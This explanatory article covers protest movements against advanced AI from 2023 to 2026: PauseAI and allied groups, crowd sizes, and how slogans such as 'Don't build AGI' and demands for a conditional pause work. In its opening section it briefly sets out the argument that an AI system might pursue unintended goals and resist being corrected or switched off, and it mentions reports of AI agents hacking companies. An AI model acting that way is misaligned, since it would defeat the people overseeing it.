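# Public protest in AI policy: how marches and slogans such as "Don't build AGI" work, and what they risk

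## Who protests against advanced AI, and what they ask for

Protest against advanced AI is a small branch of political activism that began in 2023. Protesters march, picket and rally, usually outside the offices of AI companies or near parliaments and government buildings, to make governments and companies slow or stop the development of the most capable AI systems. The best-known organisation is PauseAI, a network that started in the Netherlands. Some of the first protests drew two to five people. The largest PauseAI rally so far, in London in November 2026, drew about a thousand.

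The protesters' demands include several terms that people often use loosely. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a person, but definitions vary, and people who agree about what a system can do may still disagree about whether to call it AGI. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Frontier AI means the most capable general models at a given time, so GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it in March 2023 but no longer is. A pause is a temporary halt to training more powerful frontier models, usually until developers meet stated safety conditions, and it leaves existing models in use. A ban is a lasting legal prohibition on building AGI or superintelligence, though a pause amounts to a ban in practice if nobody can meet its conditions.

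The case for alarm starts with how AI systems are made. Developers train a model on data and rewards instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule, and they have no fully reliable way to check what goals it will pursue. If such a system outdid people at planning, persuasion and programming while pursuing something its makers never intended, people might be unable to correct it or switch it off. In the worst version of the argument, everyone dies. Competition adds to the danger, because a company that stops to check may lose its lead. Some people inside the industry hold this view. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported a warning from a researcher at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, who put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. Critics dispute different parts of the argument. Some think superintelligence is far off, some expect engineers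 to find and fix bad behaviour as they go, and others, such as the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, object that futuristic scenarios draw attention away from harms that AI does now. A contributor to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI*, a forum thread, argues that AI safety has nothing like the scientific consensus behind climate protest. That criticism is fair at least for figures like 10%, which are personal judgements with no agreed method for checking them.

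### From an open letter to the street

In March 2023, a week after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They also asked for independent audits before training, public money for safety research, and tracking of large pools of computing power. More than 30,000 people signed, among them the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk.

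No general pause followed. A year later, the institute observed that companies had instead invested vast sums in training ever larger systems. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had criticized the letter for lacking technical detail about where a pause was needed, and Bill Gates had doubted that asking one group to stop would solve the problem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who had warned about AI for years, thought six months was far too short and wanted an indefinite halt.

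Still, the letter got people using the word "pause", and it gave its supporters little to do after signing. Holly Elmore, who later founded PauseAI US, says in the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Holly Elmore* that after the letter she saw a way to act that nobody was trying.

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, had worried about AI since reading *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book. In May 2023 he put his job as head of a software firm on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht. In the usual account, the group's first public action was outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels on 23 May. PauseAI's own list of past protests has earlier entries, outside Google DeepMind's London office from 19 May and outside OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May. Sympathisers in those cities were probably already picketing while the new organisation took shape; the list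 includes two other protests with the note "not officially PauseAI". By February 2024 the list had fifteen entries, including protests at the UN building in New York, in Parliament Square in London and in Melbourne.

### The groups and their demands

PauseAI wants an international AI safety agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Its proposal would let developers train powerful general systems only if they could guarantee safety, and release a model only once it was clear that it had no dangerous capabilities. Meindertsma has argued for binding treaties and cites the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, as proof that governments can achieve them. Fournes, a former AI engineer who is now PauseAI's chief executive, acknowledges that the demand for a pause is partly a tool for organising. He wants to build a large body of voters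 who understand catastrophic risk and would support other strong measures too, but he thinks a movement needs "one clear, concrete, defensible demand to cohere around".

The name PauseAI covers several organisations, which causes a good deal of confusion. PauseAI US is separate from PauseAI Global, the international body. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) names Elmore as the American group's founder and executive director, and Elmore calls it "a separate legal entity from the other PauseAIs" in *Please vote for PauseAI US in the Donation Election*. According to PauseAI, national groups typically have their own legal entity and run their own strategy. It says that PauseAI UK was incorporated on 28 December 2023 and that PauseAI US was registered in California on 24 January 2024.

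For a time the two groups were separate mostly on paper, and PauseAI listed Elmore among the leaders of its national chapters. PauseAI has since publicly broken with her group, in *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*. They disagree about how activists should talk about people who work at AI companies. PauseAI counts attacks on a person's character as a breach of its commitment to nonviolence, while Elmore is known for blunt moral judgements of those who build AI. Readers of the announcement disagreed sharply. Several found it absurd to treat criticism of character as a kind of violence, though one of them still thought PauseAI had good reason to want distance. A news story about "PauseAI" in America may therefore be about a group that the international organisation no longer endorses.

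| Group | Start | Demand | Usual tactics | Law-breaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI Global | May 2023, Utrecht | Pause on the most powerful general AI, through a binding treaty | Rallies, coordinated international protests, volunteer training | Nonviolent, lawful protest |
| PauseAI US | Registration in January 2024 | Pause on frontier AI until it is safe to proceed | Local groups, lobbying, demonstrations | Nonviolent, lawful protest |
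| PauseAI UK | First protest in 2023; company since December 2023 | No next generation of AI without safety and democratic control | London marches, conferences, letters from politicians | Nonviolent, lawful protest |
| No AGI | Active by February 2024 | Nobody should build AGI | Pickets | Nonviolent pickets |
| Stop AI | 2024, Oakland | Permanent ban on AGI | Pickets and blockades | Nonviolent, but breaks the law on purpose |
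| Stop the AI Race | Active by 2026 | A promise from each company to stop if the others do; a US–China deal | Marches and rallies | Peaceful rallies, no blockades |
| Pull the Plug | Active by 2026 | Democratic oversight and regulation of AI | Marches, local meetings, people's assemblies | Describes itself as non-violent |

No AGI and PauseAI protested together outside OpenAI's San Francisco office in February 2024, partly over OpenAI dropping a rule against military uses of its models. Sam Kirchner, who led No AGI, then co-founded Stop AI. Unlike PauseAI, which asks for a halt that could later be lifted, Stop AI wants AGI never to be built. In July 2025 it called on the US government to shut OpenAI down. Its methods also differ from PauseAI's, and police have arrested Stop AI members for blocking OpenAI's doors.

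Stop the AI Race and Pause IA, the French PauseAI group, called a march through Paris for 14 November 2026, from the American embassy to the Chinese one and on to the Trocadéro. According to the call, published by L'Agenda Militant Indépendant as *Grande marche à Paris pour un traité sur l'IA*, the organisers wanted Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, who were about to meet at a summit of Asia-Pacific economies, to agree to end the AI arms race. They also announced marches in San Francisco, New York and Washington for the same day.

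Pull the Plug belongs in the table with some reservation. In *Let People Control AI*, its founders describe themselves as a small group of ordinary people. They complain about misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environmental cost of data centres, and they want the public to have a say over AI. A person could support all of this and still be happy for someone to build AGI. This is partly true of Irreplaceable as well, an American organisation that climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions launched in August 2026 to press for federal regulation, although its rallies do call for a "freeze" on development.

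### How many people turn up

Nobody keeps an independent tally of these protests, and most of the figures below come from reporters or from the organisers themselves.

- May 2023, London, outside Google DeepMind: two people. Joseph Miller, now director of PauseAI UK, told Foot (2026), in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*, that Alistair Stewart organised the group's first protest and that he was the only other person there.
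- 23 May 2023, Brussels, outside Microsoft's office: five, on Politico's count.
- 13 May 2024, thirteen countries, before an AI summit in Seoul. PauseAI records the number of countries and gives no total for the people.
- June 2025, London, outside Google DeepMind again: the "biggest protest yet", in PauseAI's words.
- First half of 2026, London: 300, on PauseAI's count. The group called it the largest AI safety protest to date.
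- 17 September 2026, San Francisco, outside a conference of the software company Salesforce: about two dozen at a Stop the AI Race rally, according to Torrez (2026), in *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*.
- 20 October 2026, San Francisco, outside OpenAI: about two dozen, as KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) reported. This was one stop in an Irreplaceable walkout across 50 US cities and college campuses.
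- 21 November 2026, London, from the BBC to Downing Street: about 1,000 in CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, and "hundreds" in Anadolu Agency's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi*.
- 5 December 2026, London, the same route: hundreds, according to Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*. Pull the Plug organised this one with the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

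Mills also puts the 21 November crowd at about 1,000, without saying who counted. Crowd estimates are often disputed, and "hundreds" and "about a thousand" could describe the same crowd. Either way, the London protests grew. In San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, reporters were still counting two dozen people in the autumn of 2026. KQED's number covers only one stop of the October walkout, so the national total must have been higher, but it is unclear by how much.

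Much of the autumn's momentum came from two weeks of news in September. Miller credits Jacob Coxon, whose resignation and public warning showed a wide audience that AI researchers sincerely believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Stories about AI agents hacking companies appeared at the same time. IBTimes UK's *Three AI Titans, One Terrifying Warning* (2026) reported that Altman, Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had all said AI was moving too fast, while Trump rejected a slowdown. Foot reported that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK's campaign within days.

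Signing up takes little effort, though. Even if those tens of thousands were only twenty thousand, and everyone at the November march was one of them, nineteen out of twenty stayed at home. Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026), a German article on why worry about AI sends so few people into the streets, profiles Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign full time. He explains his fear through Goethe's poem about the sorcerer's apprentice, who sets a broom to work and cannot make it stop. The movement has had people as committed as Schmidt from the start, but it has lacked the much larger number who would spend a Saturday marching.

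These protests are tiny compared with the biggest marches for other causes. Police put the London demonstration against the Iraq war in February 2003 at about 750,000 people, and its organisers claimed up to two million. Even the police figure is 750 times the size of the November 2026 march. IBTimes UK's *'I Support Genocide'* (2026) reported 325 arrests linked to a London protest over the ban on Palestine Action, a direct-action group. That is more people than PauseAI counted at its record-breaking march earlier that year.

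### Marches, letters, lobbying and advertising

A protest puts people in a public place where its target, or a camera, can see them. An open letter needs only their names, lobbying usually happens in private meetings or by telephone, and advertising needs money more than supporters. Some campaigns against advanced AI use no protest at all. Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, for instance, is a pledge that popular online video makers promote to their audiences. The plan is for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels.

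The protest groups usually do more than protest. PauseAI US claims 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails from supporters. In one year, according to a summary of *One year of PauseAI UK*, PauseAI UK ran two international conferences, gathered 63 British politicians' signatures on an open letter and helped organise a record march. PauseAI has also shown a documentary in Parliament, which it describes in *We screened an AI safety documentary in Parliament*. It also signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), alongside the Congress of Christian Leaders and an institute of the AFL-CIO, the American union federation.

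Campaigners have combined protests with other tactics since the first year. In October 2023, between a day of international PauseAI protests and a protest outside the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, *Updates from Campaign for AI Safety (2023)* told supporters about a small set of London billboards calling for a pause. ControlAI, another campaign group, was buying more advertising space there and had commissioned a YouGov poll in which 60% of UK respondents backed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. In his appeal during the September 2026 surge, Fournes asked supporters to contact journalists and legislators, bring friends to protests, and speak out online, all within a few days.

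Combining marches with lobbying makes sense for campaigners, since lobbyists can point to a march and marchers can go on to a lobbying meeting. But it also makes it harder to tell what the marches achieve. If the same people march outside a legislator's office, email her and brief her staff in one week, and she then takes up the issue, the march may have had very little to do with it.

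## What the slogan "Don't build AGI" says and leaves out

The words "don't build AGI" appeared on a sign at Sam Altman's talk at University College London on 24 May 2023. Vincent (2023), in *Sam Altman sells superintelligent sunshine as protestors call for AGI pause*, described a queue hundreds deep and a handful of protesters in front of the doors. A photo caption in a copy of the article on the website Techyes describes two young men holding signs that read "don't build AGI" and "our future, our choice".

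Protesters may well have carried a banner reading exactly "Don't build AGI", but no reliable report gives a date or place for one. The phrase is better treated as one of several "do not build it" messages that protesters have used since 2023 with small changes of wording. In Oxford in May 2023, students met Altman with signs that read "stop the AGI suicide race", according to Business Insider. Altman went over to talk to them after his speech, and one student told him to give up on AGI and work on making AI systems safe instead.

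### Two early protests

*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk with teaching him the importance* (Kahn, 2023) describes half a dozen young men protesting beside the line for a 985-seat auditorium at University College London. One of them used a megaphone to accuse Altman of having a Messiah complex. Inside, admirers crowded round Altman for selfies and business advice. Between chants, the protesters also talked with people who came over to ask what they wanted, and gave answers much more complicated than their signs.

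Alistair Stewart, a 27-year-old graduate student who helped organise the protest, told Kahn about job losses, bias, misinformation and political polarisation as well as the danger to human existence. He cited a survey of AI experts in which 48% saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or some other grave outcome. He demanded a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had "solved alignment", meaning found a way to keep a superintelligent system from acting against people. He hoped that public awareness would push politicians to regulate. The boundaries between the protest groups were evidently loose, since Stewart said that his group had no affiliation with PauseAI, but Joseph Miller remembers him as the organiser of PauseAI's first London protest that same month.

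One organiser wanted a halt that would end once researchers had solved a technical problem, while a sign at the same protest ruled out AGI with no end date. Press coverage differed in the same way. Kahn wrote that the signs called on OpenAI to abandon its efforts to develop AGI, while the headline of Vincent's article described the protesters as calling for a pause.

Gideon Futerman, an Oxford student at the protest, gave Vincent an argument that does not depend on AGI being possible. If Altman was exaggerating, he was promoting systems that already did harm, which was reason enough to stop them. If he was right about what he was building, the dangers were far greater. The argument is useful to protesters because it works on people who think AGI is hype, but it takes about half a minute to say and is too long for a sign.

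By February 2024 each position had its own organisation. When No AGI and PauseAI picketed OpenAI's San Francisco office together on the 12th, VentureBeat reported dozens of protesters and asked both organisers what would count as success. Sam Kirchner of No AGI said that "we really shouldn't be building AGI in the first place". He suggested whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer) as an alternative. Holly Elmore of PauseAI wanted an indefinite worldwide pause, until AGI was safe.

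People who object to AGI for different reasons can carry the same "Don't build AGI" sign. Kirchner feared that AGI would do everything for everyone and that people who find meaning in their work would lose it. PauseAI (2024), in its announcement of the picket, pointed out that this "Psychological Threat" would remain even if AGI killed nobody. A proof of safety would in principle satisfy someone who objects only because AGI might kill people, but someone who objects because it would leave people with nothing worth doing would reject even a perfectly safe AGI. A Stop AI protester quoted in FOX 11 Los Angeles' *'Stop AI' organization protest outside OpenAI headquarters* took a position between these two, saying that without proof of lasting safety the companies "should never build it".

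The picketers objected to military uses and demanded that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon and take no military clients. This demand was much easier to check, because a company either has such clients or does not. Elmore told VentureBeat that she would be delighted if the protest achieved only that.

### The three words, one at a time

Sociologists commonly analyze such messages as frames, which are accounts of what the problem is, who is to blame and what should be done. David Snow and Robert Benford distinguished three framing tasks for movements in *Ideology, Frame Resonance, and Participant Mobilization* (1988). Diagnostic framing identifies a problem and its cause. Prognostic framing proposes a remedy, ideally including who should carry it out and how. Motivational framing gives people a reason to act themselves, since many people agree with a cause but do nothing about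 it. Snow and Benford argued that a movement recruits better when it does all three and they fit together.

Their examples came largely from the peace movement, and their scheme is more a way of sorting messages than a tested law about AI protest. They were also writing about everything a movement says, including speeches and leaflets, so a three-word sign that does only one of the three jobs may still be effective if the people around it do the other two.

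"Don't build AGI" contains a remedy and nothing else. The remedy itself is vaguer than it looks.

The slogan "Don't build AGI" leaves out who should not build it. People can often infer this from where a protest takes place, if they know the location. Outside Altman's talk, the addressee was clear because Altman was trying to build AGI and was about to walk on stage. The same sign makes less sense outside a parliament, since legislators do not build AI systems, though they could forbid companies to do so. In a photograph on social media with the building cropped out, the words could be addressed to anyone.

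Organisers can say whom they are addressing. *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, an announcement of the international protests of October 2023, called on policymakers not to let companies build a superintelligence. It also proposed regulations and restrictions on hardware that would take effect before training began, because it is very hard to control the spread of a model afterwards. This is still a flat "do not build it" message, but a legislator could begin drafting a law from it.

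The word "build" limits the slogan to making AGI and leaves everyone free to use existing AI, which is a reasonable line. But there may be no single moment at which a company builds AGI. Developers train a series of increasingly capable models and learn much of what each one can do by testing it after training. A chief executive who wanted to follow the slogan would have to know which training run to cancel, and the slogan doesn't specify that. The 2023 open letter set a crude threshold at anything more powerful than GPT-4.

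The slogan also uses an acronym, and there seems to be no good survey figure for how many people know what it stands for. ControlAI's 2023 poll in Britain found majority support for a global ban on AI "smarter than humans", but it did not measure familiarity with the term AGI. Reporters who covered these protests repeatedly defined the term, which is some indirect evidence that it needs explaining, and their definitions differed. Kahn defined AGI as systems "as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks", Business Insider as "the point at which a machine can do anything a person can", and VentureBeat as machines that surpass human intelligence. A system could meet the first definition years before it met the others.

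OpenAI has its own definition of AGI, which Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) gives as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. PauseAI's announcement of the February 2024 picket mistakenly quoted OpenAI's charter with "all" instead of "most", which sets a much higher bar.

A campaign against "AGI" depends on a term that its opponents help to define. In September 2026, Axios reported that, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's leaders and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, openly spoke of AGI as arriving. If they are right, a demand not to build it comes too late, and the protesters need another one, such as switching it off. Otherwise, companies have begun to use the word for something less than the protesters fear.

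The slogan also leaves out the reason for its demand. A passer-by who knows the acronym still cannot tell whether the person holding the sign fears extinction, unemployment or military AI. A protester at the February 2024 picket could have feared any of these.

### Four other slogans

Protesters have tried to fill these gaps in different ways. The table below compares their slogans by wording alone, as a stranger would read them on a placard.

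| Slogan | Problem named | Demand | Addressee | Could one tell that the demand had been met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't build AGI" | None | Never make AGI | None, unless the location supplies one | Only with an agreed definition of AGI |
| "Pause AI" | None | A temporary halt of unstated scope | None | Only with a list of what must stop, and until when |
| "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable" | Human extinction | None, though a lower risk is implied | None | No, because there is no agreed way to measure the risk |
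| "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience" | Only a hint that the work is wrong | Resign | OpenAI's employees | Yes, one employee at a time |
| "Stop the AI Race" | Competition between developers | End the competition | None | Not from these words, though the organisers' full demand is easy to check |

"Pause AI" avoids the acronym "AGI", and most people can see that a pause is less than a ban. But taken literally, it covers far too much, since a spam filter is AI too. The slogan also leaves out that the pause would apply only to the most powerful systems and would involve a treaty, which PauseAI says China would also have to sign.

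No reliable source gives a date or place for a placard with the words "10 percent extinction risk is not acceptable". The number itself goes back to Stewart's survey figure in 2023 and appears again in the Anthropic researcher's warning in 2026. The slogan states the problem forcefully but offers no remedy, which makes it almost the reverse of "Don't build AGI". It also invites the question of whether 5% or 1% would be acceptable, and how anyone would know the difference. TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024) shows a protester in London on 13 May 2024 whose sign gave no number and instead compared the human race to Russian roulette.

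At the San Francisco leg of the same day of protests, KQED found about a dozen people outside OpenAI. One of their signs read "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience", and another read "When in doubt, pause". Apart from its missing diagnosis, the first is the most complete message in the table by Snow and Benford's standard. An engineer entering the building knows that the message is meant for her and what she would have to do, and she could do it that afternoon without waiting for Congress. But her resignation would change little, because OpenAI can replace one engineer and a resignation creates no rule for any other company. A resignation with a public warning can do more, as Jacob Coxon's did in September 2026, but the sign doesn't mention a warning.

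### The Stop the AI Race marches

The slogan "Stop the AI Race" originally named a company. In September 2025 Michaël Trazzi sat outside Google DeepMind's London office, on hunger strike, with a placard that read "Google stop the AI race", as Dazed reported. The group he later organised in San Francisco dropped Google's name from the slogan and explained its demand for a conditional pause in a single sentence: the head of every major AI lab "must publicly commit to pausing frontier model development", on condition that all the other major labs in the world credibly do so too.

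The condition answers the usual objection that a company loses its lead if it stops alone. A company that makes the promise loses nothing until the others have made and kept the same promise.

The organisers also chose a demand close to what the chief executives had already said. They wanted to turn those remarks into promises while the remarks were still recent. Stop The AI Race (2026) listed them in its announcement of the second march. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that he would be open to a conditional pause. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had said there that he would "figure something out" if the race were only between him and Hassabis. OpenAI's charter had long included a commitment to stop competing with another lab that was closer to AGI. But the organisers complained that in February Anthropic had quietly dropped its commitment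 to pause if its AI became too dangerous, and that OpenAI was weakening its safety commitments.

The first San Francisco march took place on Saturday 21 March 2026. Three weeks earlier, PauseAI UK and other groups had marched in London with a similar demand. They wanted chief executives to publicly support a pause, which PauseAI (2026) called a first step towards binding international regulation. The San Francisco protesters marched from Anthropic to OpenAI and then to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, counted "dozens" of them. According to Futurism, Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history. Both could be true, because earlier protests were so small, though VentureBeat had also counted "dozens" outside OpenAI in 2024. Trazzi told Campbell that the pause would be enforceable once everyone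 had agreed to it. He argued that it was needed because AI that can automate AI research and improve itself is dangerous, and that the heads of the labs themselves say the risk is real.

The organisers first announced the second march for 27 June, with a route ending in Dolores Park. It took place on 11 July, and this time Google was a target along with OpenAI and Anthropic. Beforehand, Trazzi expected about 200 people from thirteen groups. The planned speakers included the Berkeley professor Will Fithian and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for two decades. The blogger Scott Alexander predicted that about half the marchers would come from groups protesting about other issues, such as data centres.

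In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (2026), Robin Sloan, a novelist who has worked with language models for ten years, describes a polite, slightly goofy procession with a marching band. He estimates the crowd in the low hundreds, up from two dozen at the same group's rally in September. He would have stayed away from a march against AI in general, but he joined this one because he admired its demand, which was an actual objective that the companies could conceivably meet. He adds that he is not calling for a ban on language models.

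*You should come to The AI Protest*, an essay for possible marchers, shows another advantage of the conditional demand. It invited employees of the companies on the route to join. It argued that they would not be opposing their employers, because the companies had already hinted at support for a conditional pause without committing to one. That invitation would be hard to make under a banner that read "Don't build AGI", and impossible under "Quit your job". The essay did warn employees that some people in the crowd would be telling them to quit.

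### How close Anthropic came

Sloan also noticed that Anthropic had published something very like the marchers' demand. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark write in *When AI builds itself* that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause frontier development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* dates the piece to 4 June 2026. Anthropic's institute would help develop ways for labs to check that others had really stopped. If those existed, they write, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier did the same and could show it.

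The statement came eleven weeks after the march in March, but there is no direct evidence that the march led to it. Hassabis had voiced a similar idea in January. In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), Clark said that the aim was to give people a sense of what was coming, and that the company wanted lawmakers to know about self-improving AI early. Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was preparing to go public. The company had several possible motives, and the protest may not have been one of them.

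Sloan thought that Anthropic's wording had the same spirit, encumbered by a few extra clauses. That is generous because, as Trazzi objected, a company that "expects" to do something has not committed to it. Anthropic could later decide not to pause without breaking any promise. The extra clauses also contain most of the difficulty, which the marchers' sentence covers with the single word "credibly". Favaro and Clark say that a pause would need several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. Someone would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Training runs are also much easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that secretly carried on might take the lead.

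What a conditional promise to stop can achieve depends on what each lab prefers. Suppose there are two labs, and both would rather stop together than race, but neither wants to stop alone. If each also prefers stopping together to continuing alone, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game. Each lab would gladly stop if it were sure the other would, so an honest public promise helps by providing some of that assurance. If each lab would rather continue alone and win, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. A promise then does little by itself, because each lab does better by making it and quietly breaking it, and only inspection or punishment can hold the pause together. A chief executive's statement cannot show which game the labs are playing, since someone who planned to cheat would make the same promise.

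Anyone can tell whether Altman has made the promise the marchers demand. But all the chief executives could make it and still carry on training new models, each waiting for the others to stop. The promise is a first step, and the marchers would then need the inspections that Anthropic describes.

Another obstacle may be antitrust law, which stops competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Felstead (2026) warned that it might prevent a coordinated pause even if the labs wanted one. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that by the end of July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition urging Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI. Critics of the petition raised objections that apply equally to the march. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington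 for a way to slow AI* quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the signatories' companies "could just stop". Others suspected big labs of wanting rules that keep smaller competitors out.

Sinofsky's jibe is less damaging than it sounds, at least to the marchers. Favaro and Clark answer that one lab could stop immediately, but that this would only change which lab is in front. Catalini's question is harder to answer because the demand does cover Chinese labs, and a single one of them could keep the condition from ever being met.

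Trazzi's group has since made other demands under the same name. For a later march, from OpenAI to Anthropic to City Hall, it called on San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within the city. Trazzi explained that Amodei and Altman had by then spoken in favour of government intervention, and that the federal government had not responded. A city is a much less promising place to stop a global race, since a company can train a model in a data centre elsewhere. The group could keep its slogan when it addressed the city because the slogan doesn't specify who should act.

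### The case for a flat prohibition, and the case against

Despite these gaps, protesters can chant "Don't build AGI", and passersby can remember it after one glance. The marchers' full demand for a conditional pause is too long for that, which is presumably why they marched as Stop the AI Race and left the condition to the speeches.

A flat prohibition is also harder to dilute. The American nuclear freeze movement of the early 1980s made a mutual demand, like the conditional pause. It wanted the United States and the Soviet Union both to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. In May 1983 the House of Representatives passed a weakened freeze resolution, and later that month it voted to fund the new MX missile. Politicians could support both. An AI company can likewise welcome a conditional pause in principle and go on exactly as before, but it cannot credibly welcome "Don't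 build AGI" while building AGI. It could still evade the demand by calling the new system something else, which is easier when people understand the acronym only vaguely.

Supporters of blunt demands also argue that someone has to be the first to say what others consider unsayable. If nobody proposes leaving AGI unbuilt, the debate is about how fast to build it and under what rules, and a pause looks like the extreme option. Once someone proposes a ban, a pause may look moderate. This is plausible, and it would help PauseAI even if no government ever adopted a ban, but it is harder to show that it has happened with AI. Talk of slowing down became respectable in 2026, but that year also brought startling advances and public warnings from inside the labs, which would have changed the debate even without protests.

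The practical objection to a flat prohibition is that it doesn't tell an official what to do next. A minister who is half persuaded by the protesters cannot partly comply with it. She could require tests before training, limit access to the largest computing clusters or open talks with China, but the slogan suggests none of these. The wording is partly to blame. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* quotes Stop AI's call on the US government to shut down OpenAI and every other company that builds AGI. That demand specifies who should act and what they should do. It also makes clear how much the group is asking for, and few officials will treat closing OpenAI as a starting point for negotiation.

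Finally, people may take the slogan for opposition to all AI. Someone can oppose AGI and still use a chatbot every day, but a stranger who does not know what the G stands for will probably assume they are against AI. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* addresses the objection that a mass movement could "drift, polarise, or turn anti-AI", and says that much of PauseAI's structure exists to prevent this. Sloan's account suggests that such a reputation could keep supporters away, since he would not have come to an anti-AI march.

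However, a more careful slogan only partly protects protesters from being misread. Sloan had admired the precision of the July 2026 march. Two months later, when Stop the AI Race rallied outside the Salesforce conference, Torrez reported that the protesters had gathered "to express their disapproval of artificial intelligence".

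## Joining extinction warnings with jobs, data centres and other grievances

Allies can shape the public's idea of a protest's purpose as much as its slogan can. Many people who have never worried about superintelligence object to AI because it threatens their job, copies their drawings, watches them, helps armies choose targets or needs a data centre on the edge of their town. By early 2025, PauseAI UK had never drawn as many as 50 people to a protest. To a group that small, these objectors look like ready supporters, but they want different things.

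A pause on training leaves existing models in use, so it does not help an illustrator whose clients already use an image generator. The British group Mad Youth Organise wants to tax technology companies to pay for mental health programmes, which would not stop any training runs. Some demands do serve both causes, since a town that blocks a data centre takes a little computing power away from someone, and a court that makes companies pay for training data makes the next model more expensive. But a campaigner could get everything she wanted on copyright without preventing anyone from building AGI.

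Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, argues for a narrow campaign in *One year of PauseAI UK*. He expects people to become frightened of future AI as the technology improves, and to look for a group with "pause" in its name. He admits that campaigners often have short-term reasons to water down their demands, and thinks the name makes this harder. Many of his members had never campaigned before, and he avoids party politics partly for their sake. He is less strict about reasons than about demands. He considers job losses and autonomous weapons important in themselves and also a "stepping stone" towards worrying about extinction.

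The case for joining extinction warnings with other grievances is that extinction is hard to march about. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaigning and policy organisations, argue that people avoid thinking about death, are bad at imagining exponential growth and cannot see how the story involves them. They report that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. They also wrote in November 2025 that extinction warnings had not produced sustained mobilisation, which was a fair description then but is harder to defend after the London crowds of 2026. People who are concerned about AI do not necessarily support a pause, and someone newly worried about her job may want retraining or a union instead.

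### The London march of 28 February 2026

PauseAI UK tried the broad approach with Pull the Plug, which was then a few months old. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* identifies the group's founders as Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, a co-founder of Extinction Rebellion. Pull the Plug wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people hear from experts and then make binding decisions. Its *About Us* page says the group is not "anti-AI". The procedure it demands might not produce the result PauseAI wants, because an assembly could hear all the evidence and vote to carry on building.

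PauseAI announced one demand for the day, that the head of every AI company publicly support a conditional pause, with independent auditors to check that everyone had stopped. The organisers advertised the event under two names, "AI Safety March" and "March Against the Machines".

The marchers gathered outside OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road and walked through King's Cross to Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, briefly stopping traffic on a main road. There were speeches at each stop. Crowd estimates varied widely by source. In a mocking column, *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, Evans (2026) counted 100 at the opening rally. Real Media's *Pull the Plug* estimated a couple of hundred. Transformer reported about 300 at the peak, and Pull the Plug claimed 500 over the whole day. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands",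 which is almost certainly wrong.

The best description of the placards is in *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026), by a first-time protester who expects superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it. About half the placards carried PauseAI's messages. A third belonged to Pull the Plug, and some of those showed only a sad-looking electrical socket. People had made the rest themselves. One PauseAI placard had a much fuller version of the 2023 slogan: "just don't build AGI until there's expert consensus it won't cause human extinction". This version includes a reason and a condition for ending the ban, but a passing driver would struggle to read it. Transformer reported that a picture-book author had spent six hours making a flag with the words "AI is the thief of everything".

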